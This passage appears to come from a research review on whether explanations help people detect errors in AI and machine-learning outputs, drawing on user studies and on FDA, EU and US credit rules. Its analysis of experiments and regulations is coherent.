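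Being able to predict a model's output does not, therefore, make a person better at catching its errors. A person needs only arithmetic to predict the $1,516,000, but to reject it they have to notice that hardly anyone wants three bathrooms with one bedroom, and the formula does not include the number of bedrooms.

### What makes a rationale slow to check

To keep models readable, researchers need to know which kinds of complexity make them harder to understand. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied this in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, using questions about invented aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw a situation, a set of rules about one alien's tastes and a recommended meal, then judged whether the meal followed the rules. A parallel version used symptoms and drugs.

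The researchers varied three things:

- **Length.** The rules had 2, 6 or 10 lines, and the part of a rule that named the foods had 2 or 5 terms.
- **New concepts.** A set of rules introduced between one and five, for example by defining "windy" as "checking the news or coughing". The rules either named the concept or repeated its full definition wherever it applied.
- **Repetition.** The same conditions appeared in between one and five places.

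Almost every increase in complexity slowed people down, and extra lines and new concepts had a much larger effect than repeated conditions. People seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple ones that each defined a term for the next, although Narayanan and colleagues had expected named concepts to save time. A related paper, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), tests the same choice, again with the hypothesis that named concepts would make people faster.

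The finding about lines supports methods such as CORELS, which penalize every rule. It also suggests that the number of parts only roughly indicates how hard a model is to read. RuleFit and the IAIML methods have about the same number of parts, but a typical RuleFit rule combines three or four conditions, while an IAIML pattern has at most two.

Participants in these experiments checked whether an output followed from the stated rules. A meal could follow from rules that were wrong about the alien, and the participants had no way to find out. A loan officer who confirms that a refusal follows from the bank's decision tree is in the same position.

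### Auditors and developers

Defenders of simple models can reply that these participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on each decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that experts, other tasks or other kinds of model might give different results. They tested only linear formulas for apartment prices, and some people may have distrusted a model that ignored six of the eight facts they saw.

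The researchers' own work shows how a developer can use a readable model. Although the formula distracted their participants, the researchers used it to see that the model put far too high a value on extra bathrooms. They then chose unusual apartments where this error would matter. They say that such an analysis would have been harder with a black box.

An auditor has time to read a model line by line and look for bad rules, whereas a loan officer is assessing one applicant. Caruana's discovery of the asthma rule and Rudin's work on the electrical grid were both audits in this sense. Most of the evidence that readable models help auditors comes from such cases, which people tend to report when the auditor found something. This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment, but the apartment experiments do not contradict it, because nobody asked the participants to look for faults in the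 formula.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a decision aid should warn users about unusual cases, ask for their own estimate before showing the model's, and show the model's workings only on request. A bank could do all of this with a simple model that its auditors had already read in full.

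## Whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones

Fok and Weld claim that explanations help only when they let people check the answer. To support this, they compiled a table of 29 task settings, including the apartment experiment, in which people made decisions with a model's advice and an explanation.

| Result | Task settings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No complementary performance | 21 | Loans, recidivism, apartment prices, sepsis treatment |
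| Complementary performance, but the advice and a confidence score alone also produced it | 3 | Sentiment of reviews, logic questions |
| Complementary performance with the explanation | 5 | Mazes, trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia |

Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed checking in the last five settings and in none of the other 24. The chance of picking exactly those five at random is about 1 in 119,000. But Fok and Weld made these judgements themselves, after the studies had reported their results.

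Fok and Weld could have classified some of the explanations differently. Two studies asked multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld class the explanations in one as uncheckable and those in the other, where people could question the model further, as checkable. They also class written arguments for the answers to logic questions as uncheckable, although a careful reader can look for a flaw in an argument. The table shows a real pattern, but it is a weak test of the theory. A stronger test would vary how easy an answer is to check and keep everything else the same.

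### Mazes of three sizes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), one of the five successes in the table, reports a test of this kind. In five studies, 731 people recruited online had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

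The first study, with 340 people, used mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Showing the path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted a wrong suggestion on the small and medium mazes, but on the large ones people accepted wrong suggestions less often when they saw the path. If the published estimates are log odds, as they appear to be, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion on a large maze were between 2.4 and 16 times as high without the path.

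Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by weighing the effort of each option against its benefit. A person can solve the maze, check the suggested path or accept it unchecked. Checking saves almost no work on a small maze, but a large maze takes so long to solve that tracing the suggested path becomes the easiest way to be sure of the answer.

The other four studies varied the costs and benefits more directly:

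- The second replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right"). People accepted more wrong suggestions, and the directions appeared to be no better than no explanation at all.
- The third turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion.
- The fourth paid either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when more money was at stake.
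- The fifth measured how much pay people would give up to get the explanation. They gave up more on medium mazes than on small ones, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

The second study is the most informative because the directions and the highlighted path contain the same information and differ only in how much effort they take to check. The result with the blue path is much weaker evidence because it comes from only 15 people, who each saw three wrong suggestions. Software that can turn the path blue has already detected the error, so it could withdraw the suggestion instead.

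The explanations also showed reliably whether a suggestion was right, which real ones rarely do. A path always reached the exit when the suggestion was right and always broke a rule when it was wrong.

### Biographies that fit several professions

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) got a seemingly opposite result in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. In their experiment, 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A model suggested a profession, and about half of the participants also saw LIME highlights on the words that had most influenced the model. The experiment focused on 14 biographies that the model had classified wrongly.

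Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no help from the model. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular profession, then

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2)/0.8.

A biography scores 0 if everyone chooses the same profession for it and 1 if people split evenly among the five. The "easy" biographies scored below 0.25, meaning that more than 80% of people chose the same profession.

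On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted the wrong suggestion less often than people who did not. This advantage shrank as difficulty increased and may have reversed on the hardest biographies. The evidence for this change is modest, because it was statistically significant for agreement with the model (*p* = 0.039) but not for accuracy (*p* = 0.118). Even on easy biographies, people with highlights chose the model's wrong answer more often than people who had never seen its suggestion.

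Explanations helped with hard mazes and with easy biographies. These results are consistent because the two tasks were hard for different reasons. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one right exit, and anyone can follow a path to it. A hard biography is hard because several professions fit it, not because it takes longer to read. Someone with patients, students and publications might be a physician, surgeon, psychologist or professor, and highlighting the word "patients" does not show which.

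On an easy biography, the reader knows the answer and can see when the model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that highlights could therefore help people supervise large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. Doctors, however, mostly want help with cases they are unsure about. Zhang and colleagues point out that medical images resemble the biographies in that an unclear scan is no more complex than a clear one.

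### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) treats these reasons as an explanation of why the answer is right, without assuming they describe how the model reached it. Fok and Weld think this kind of explanation can help.

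In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw responses from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. A response could include an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither.

| Response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference (points) |
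|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first difference is negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Adding an explanation made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but people shown sources still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

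One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but opened none. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. They also spent about twice as long on the question.

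Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil followed a "yes" answer but gave the country's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, or roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the answers that came with such explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was wrong but consistent. Kim and colleagues had not planted the contradictions, and because there were only three, differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

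### Full texts, quoted passages and AI explanations

If people rarely follow links, a designer can put the evidence on the screen. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Show me the evidence*, a study in which 208 people each assessed eight factual claims. An AI gave a verdict on each claim and stated how certain it was. Participants could open two documents that the verdict was based on. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

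Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. This is mostly evidence about what people find useful, which may not be what makes them accurate.

In an early trial of the experiment, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true. People read the documents, which were enough to answer the question, and often ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and limited people to five minutes per claim. People may have little need for a model's verdict when the evidence is short enough to read in full.

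Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also measured accuracy. They asked 162 members of the public to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, a second had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

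Overall accuracy differed little among the groups, but acceptance differed a lot. People with the full article accepted 71.5% of the answers, people with passages 64.7% and people with explanations 86.5%. These averages are enough to estimate how well each group separated right answers from wrong ones. Let *r* be the share of right answers that people accepted and *w* the share of wrong answers that they accepted. Then

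acceptance = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w*

accuracy = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*).

Solving the two equations for each group gives the last two columns:

| Support | Time per answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted (estimate) | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

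People with explanations were the fastest but missed more than half of the errors. Irons and colleagues confirm that they were significantly worse at catching errors than either of the other groups. People with passages caught the most errors but also rejected more right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain everything they needed. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to a species, people with the full text were more accurate than people with explanations. For simple answers, such as a location, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy.

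Both this experiment and the one with Theta tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. The researchers had asked a language model to justify the wrong answers, and a model prompted to answer correctly might write something less persuasive. Irons and colleagues also told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. That AI was actually instructed to justify the answer, though some of its explanations disputed it anyway. The results show what happens when a fluent argument supports a wrong answer, but not how often users encounter such arguments in ordinary use.

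### A score for how well errors show

Overall accuracy can hide this problem, because people who accept nearly every answer score well when the model is nearly always right. If the AI in the last experiment had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the group with explanations would have been about 95% accurate and the group with the full article about 90%. The group with explanations would still have missed most of the AI's errors.

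Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score that avoids this. They call the quality it measures error verifiability, meaning how well a model's written justification helps a reader judge whether its answer is correct. A reader first judges each answer without the justification. This sorts the answers into four groups:

1. right answers that the reader judged correctly;
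2. right answers that the reader wrongly rejected;
3. wrong answers that the reader judged correctly;
4. wrong answers that the reader wrongly accepted.

A reader then judges the answers with the justification in view. If *v*₁ to *v*₄ are the shares of correct judgements in the four groups, the balanced score is

(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄)/4.

A reader who accepts every answer scores 1 in the first two groups and 0 in the others, so the overall score is 0.5, the same as for guessing, even if the model is right 90% of the time. Splitting the answers by the reader's first judgement also keeps cases the reader could have judged anyway from dominating the result.

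Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on competition mathematics problems, half of which had wrong answers by design. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them. Each student judged eight answers in each condition, so the difference was about four judgements out of 152. That is far too small to show that justifications do harm, but it gives no sign that they helped. These students could often work out for themselves whether an answer was right, so justifications could add little.

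The rest of the paper uses three language models instead of people as readers. Their agreement with the students was moderate (about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the findings below are a guide to what might happen with people.

Zhu and colleagues followed two small models through training. Accuracy on school arithmetic problems rose by as much as 56 percentage points, while the balanced score barely changed. For one model, the readers' success on wrong answers that had first fooled them fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after a training stage based on which of two responses people prefer. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this stage removes clues to errors by making all responses more fluent, including the wrong ones.

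They also compared seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, on five sets of questions. The most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores. This may be partly because a model that gets only the hardest questions wrong leaves readers with only hard errors to catch, even if its justifications are no worse. Whatever the cause, people reading a more accurate model's answers would see fewer errors and find each one harder to spot.

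### What made errors easier to catch

Zhu and colleagues next rewrote the justifications without changing the answers. Numbered steps, a more formal style and simpler language did not reliably help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Uncertain wording for the answers in which the model had least confidence did not reliably help either, because the model's confidence often did not indicate which answers were wrong.

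Two methods did help. For mathematics, a language model compared the justification with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the balanced score by 0.024 to 0.083. This method did not work reliably for factual questions. For those, a stronger model fact-checked each claim in the justification and marked the ones it found false or could not confirm, which raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086.

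Both methods add information that the original justification lacked, whereas the methods that failed only changed its wording. The gains are small, however. The second method needs a stronger model to check every claim, and a user with access to that model might do better to ask it for the answer. The user also has to trust that model's marks, unless each one comes with a source they can read.

This fits the results with people. In the wildlife experiment, the quoted passages were less polished than the explanations, but they came from the article that determined whether an answer was right.

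### What expertise adds

All these experiments used members of the public or students. Specialists who know what a right answer looks like might do much better. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Yin that supports this. Showing people how much each feature contributed helped them rely on a model more appropriately in a task they knew something about, but not in one they knew little about. However, Fok and Weld's table lists no complementary performance for either task.

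Wrong advice can mislead specialists too. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave 265 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. About half were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. The wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate, whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

The most direct test of explanations with clinicians is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. They showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians first worked alone, then with a model's predictions. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such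 as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis.

| Condition | Change from the clinicians' accuracy alone (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

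The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points of accuracy that clinicians lost when shown biased models, and that difference was not statistically significant. These clinicians knew enough medicine to see that a patch of bone is not evidence of pneumonia. The experiment does not show whether they didn't use the heat maps to check for such errors, or saw the problem and still had to make the diagnosis from scratch, as in Fok and Weld's lung cancer example.

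People without medical training may also not know what to ask or tell the model. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used leading language models to work out what might be wrong with a patient and what to do about it. The participants identified relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people who used whatever resources they normally would. Users could therefore decide badly even when the model gave a good answer.

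Knowing where a particular model fails may be as useful as knowing the subject. Blanchard and colleagues report that a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Cabrera and colleagues told people about the kinds of cases in which a system tends to fail, and this improved their detection of errors in three tasks. People can use such a description to decide which outputs to examine, whereas a general warning applies equally to all of them. Finding the pattern of failures requires testing the model first.

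Knowing how language models work can also correct the belief that a model's step-by-step answer describes how it reached that answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Many held this belief, but three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected it. Such knowledge removes one bad reason for accepting a wrong answer, though nobody has shown that it makes people better at spotting one.

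### Four conditions for a useful check

Together, the experiments support four conditions under which an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones: the question has a settled answer, the person knows what a right answer looks like, checking an answer takes much less effort than working it out, and the person can compare the output with evidence from outside the model.

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. It is strongest for the effort of checking, because written directions and a highlighted path gave people the same information but led to different decisions. The evidence on settled answers comes largely from comparing mazes with biographies, which differ in many other ways. The evidence on expertise shows that knowing the subject is not enough, but few experiments have given experts and lay people the same outputs and explanations to check.

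The last condition needs careful wording because the model itself can supply the explanation. In the maze studies, the AI drew the path but could not move the walls, and people caught its errors by comparing the two. A persuasive paragraph about Brazil's population gives readers nothing to check it against unless they do the division or open a source.

Even when all four conditions hold, people may not bother to check. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link, and the people solving mazes took more care when a right answer was worth 50 cents instead of one cent. An organisation that relies on its staff to catch a model's errors therefore has to give them time and a reason to check, as well as material to check the answers against.

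## What regulators and courts accept as an explanation

In the United States, some medical software escapes regulation as a medical device, but only if a clinician can check the basis for its advice. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document dated 29 January. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

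1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or recommends options.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

### Why software that reads images is excluded

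The first criterion depends only on the type of input, so a neural network that reads chest X-rays fails it however well anyone can explain the network's outputs, while software that reads a radiologist's written report can pass. In one of the FDA's examples, software takes a patient's age, sex and a report of low bone density, and lists follow-up options such as regular scans or exercise. For blood sugar, the FDA counts a single laboratory result as medical information and the stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern, though it acknowledges a continuum between the two.

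The FDA treats image software as a device because of the wording of the law, and adds that such products have been regulated as devices for many years. It does not argue that doctors are unable to check the software, and the device category is wider than a concern about checking would justify. For example, a program that outlines the chambers of the heart is a device even though a doctor can easily see whether the outline is correct.

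### What a developer should disclose

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell the doctor:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients;
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be;
- in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data they relied on and the results of clinical studies;
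- relevant facts about the patient at hand, including any input that is missing or looks wrong.

These recommendations are not binding, and a developer may use another approach that lets doctors review the basis for the advice. The FDA wants the background information in plain language even if the software is complex or proprietary.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which it says increases under time pressure. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the rules would apply if the same software predicted the risk for the next 24 hours.

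The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern only with an aerospace paper from 2004. There is better evidence that clinicians follow wrong advice, such as Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with biased models, but that experiment did not compare urgent decisions with unhurried ones. The argument that urgent decisions leave too little time for review needs less evidence, since nobody can review a recommendation without time to read it.

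### Whether a doctor can check one recommendation

Whether the disclosures are enough depends on the software. In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatment options for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. It names the practice guideline it follows and shows how the patient's details match its criteria and whether any expected information was missing. A doctor can open the guideline and confirm that the advice follows from it. In another example, a program ranks cancer drugs for a patient and identifies the clinical studies whose participants most resembled that patient, so the doctor can read them.

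A recommendation from a statistical model with hundreds of inputs is harder to check. If the developer discloses that few people in the validation study were over 85, a doctor has good reason to be wary of the model's recommendation for a patient aged 88. But for a patient of 60, the disclosures are only evidence of the model's average reliability, and the doctor can't use them to check this particular recommendation.

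The FDA seems partly aware of this. It writes that understanding how the logic was applied to the patient will help the doctor, and that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. It also lists machine learning among the methods that a developer could summarise, but doesn't say how to describe a neural network's logic for one patient. A developer could therefore follow most of the FDA's recommendations and still leave the doctor unable to spot a wrong answer. A usability test that included some wrong answers from the software would reveal this.

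The guidance also contains a check against domain knowledge. The heart-risk software would lose its favourable treatment if it used genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation. More generally, the FDA expects "well-understood and accepted sources", such as textbooks and clinical guidelines, to support the relevance of patient information. This requirement would count against a model that had found a real but unfamiliar sign of disease.

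Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but it counts as a device, which the FDA may have to clear or approve before sale. The law thus accepts a doctor's review in place of the regulator's, and when the doctor cannot review the advice, the regulator looks at safety and effectiveness instead. This is close to London's proposal to approve models for a stated task based on test results.

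### A refusal over a €10 phone contract

European law starts from the person a decision affects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a woman it calls CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, had rated her not creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more. It had given her a score and said that certain social and demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient. The firm provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the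 ruling, decided that the firm did not have to.

CK then went to a second court, which noticed that the information the firm had given her, including the score, showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to a refusal. This was a clear sign that the explanation was false. A court-appointed expert thought that CK should receive the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the firm's account.

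The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in CK's position a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The Court reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest decisions based solely on automated processing, as the GDPR allows, and that they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

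The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company that handed over all of a network's weights would therefore break the rule, even though its account was faithful. An easily understood explanation that did not match the computation would also break it, because the procedure described must be the one "actually applied". The duty requires an explanation that is both faithful and intelligible, a combination that Rudin says only a simple model can provide. A bank that used the two-question loan tree could comply by showing the applicant the tree.

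For a complex model, the Court suggested a less demanding explanation. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company can give this counterfactual explanation without simplifying or publishing its model.

Companies can no longer refuse to explain a score simply by citing trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal one must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. CK can find out why the firm thought she would not pay €10 a month, but the firm does not have to show that its prediction was right.

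### Article 86 and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The right covers most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness (*New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, from the leasing industry body Leaseurope, 2026). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 can also apply when a human makes the decision, such as a loan officer relying on a score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide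 the right.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, an amendment postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The amended text (artificialintelligenceact.eu) delays only the first three sections of Chapter III, which will apply to systems such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it is not affected. The law firm A&O Shearman confirms in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that provisions the amendment did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026, though it does not mention Article 86 by name.

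The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that until those rules apply, it has no high-risk system to explain. Its argument is stronger because high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, these provisions leave Article 86 with little to apply to before December 2027, and a bank that kept its old credit model unchanged might avoid it for longer. The amendment includes no explanation of how these dates fit together.

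### Whether current methods would satisfy Article 86

Even when the right clearly applies, common explanation methods may not satisfy it. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that local post-hoc explanations in their current form could count as appropriate under Article 86, because they are often uninformative about complex models. They think companies would have to add information, such as how far an explanation holds, and they leave open whether even this would be enough for regulation.

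European case law gives a company some grounds to disagree. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the standard from CK's case also applies to Article 86, because both rights concern "meaningful" explanations and both exist so that people can use their other rights. If so, a company could point out that the Court suggested counterfactuals, one of the methods that Günther and colleagues found uninformative for complex models. BEUC does not make this argument, and wants explanations detailed enough for consumers to recognise discrimination and breaches of the Act.

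The two sides judge explanations by different standards. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because she owes €9,000, and that it would have approved her if she had owed €5,000. If she paid off the debt last year, she can contest the refusal immediately, even though she learns almost nothing about how the model assesses other applicants. But she cannot tell whether a younger applicant would have fared better, or whether owing €3,000 would also lead to approval. The mathematical objection is therefore weak when the problem is an error in the data, but strong when the applicant suspects discrimination or wants to plan a new application.

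### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have a narrower duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", as the law firm WBK quotes it in *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*.

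In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) stated that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, this requirement applies even to models so opaque that the lender cannot accurately identify the reasons.

The CFPB withdrew the circular and 66 other documents on 12 May 2025 in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The bureau had adopted a general policy against issuing guidance, and it said that it might reinstate some documents after a review. It did not dispute the content of any of them in the notice. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* points out that these documents never had the force of law. Lenders still owe applicants specific reasons because the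 withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, which are legally binding. However, the bureau's statement that complexity is no excuse is no longer official guidance.

A lender with a complex model could rank features by their SHAP scores to try to find the principal reasons. But as Bilodeau and colleagues proved, the applicant could not tell from those scores alone which changes would help.

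### What each rule requires

| Rule | Readable model | Checkable output | Evidence of testing | Reasons a person can contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | No | Partly, since a doctor must be able to review the basis | Recommended | No, because the doctor makes the decision |
| GDPR, after CK's case | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | Not in this article | Probably, if the standard from CK's case carries over |
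| US credit refusals | No | No | No | Yes, but only the principal reasons |

None of the rules requires a readable model, although the three credit rules would be much easier for a lender to follow with one. Treating medicine and credit differently also makes sense, because doctors can often check a model's advice, while lenders cannot check a prediction about repayment and so must give reasons instead of proof.

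The credit rules have a gap when the explanation is false. The problem came to light in CK's case only because her very good score contradicted the refusal. If the firm had sent her a poor score and a plausible list of factors, she would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. Data protection authorities can demand whatever information they need from a company. They could therefore change one entry in an applicant's record, have the company run the model again and compare the result with what the applicant was told. An applicant can run this test only if the lender agrees.
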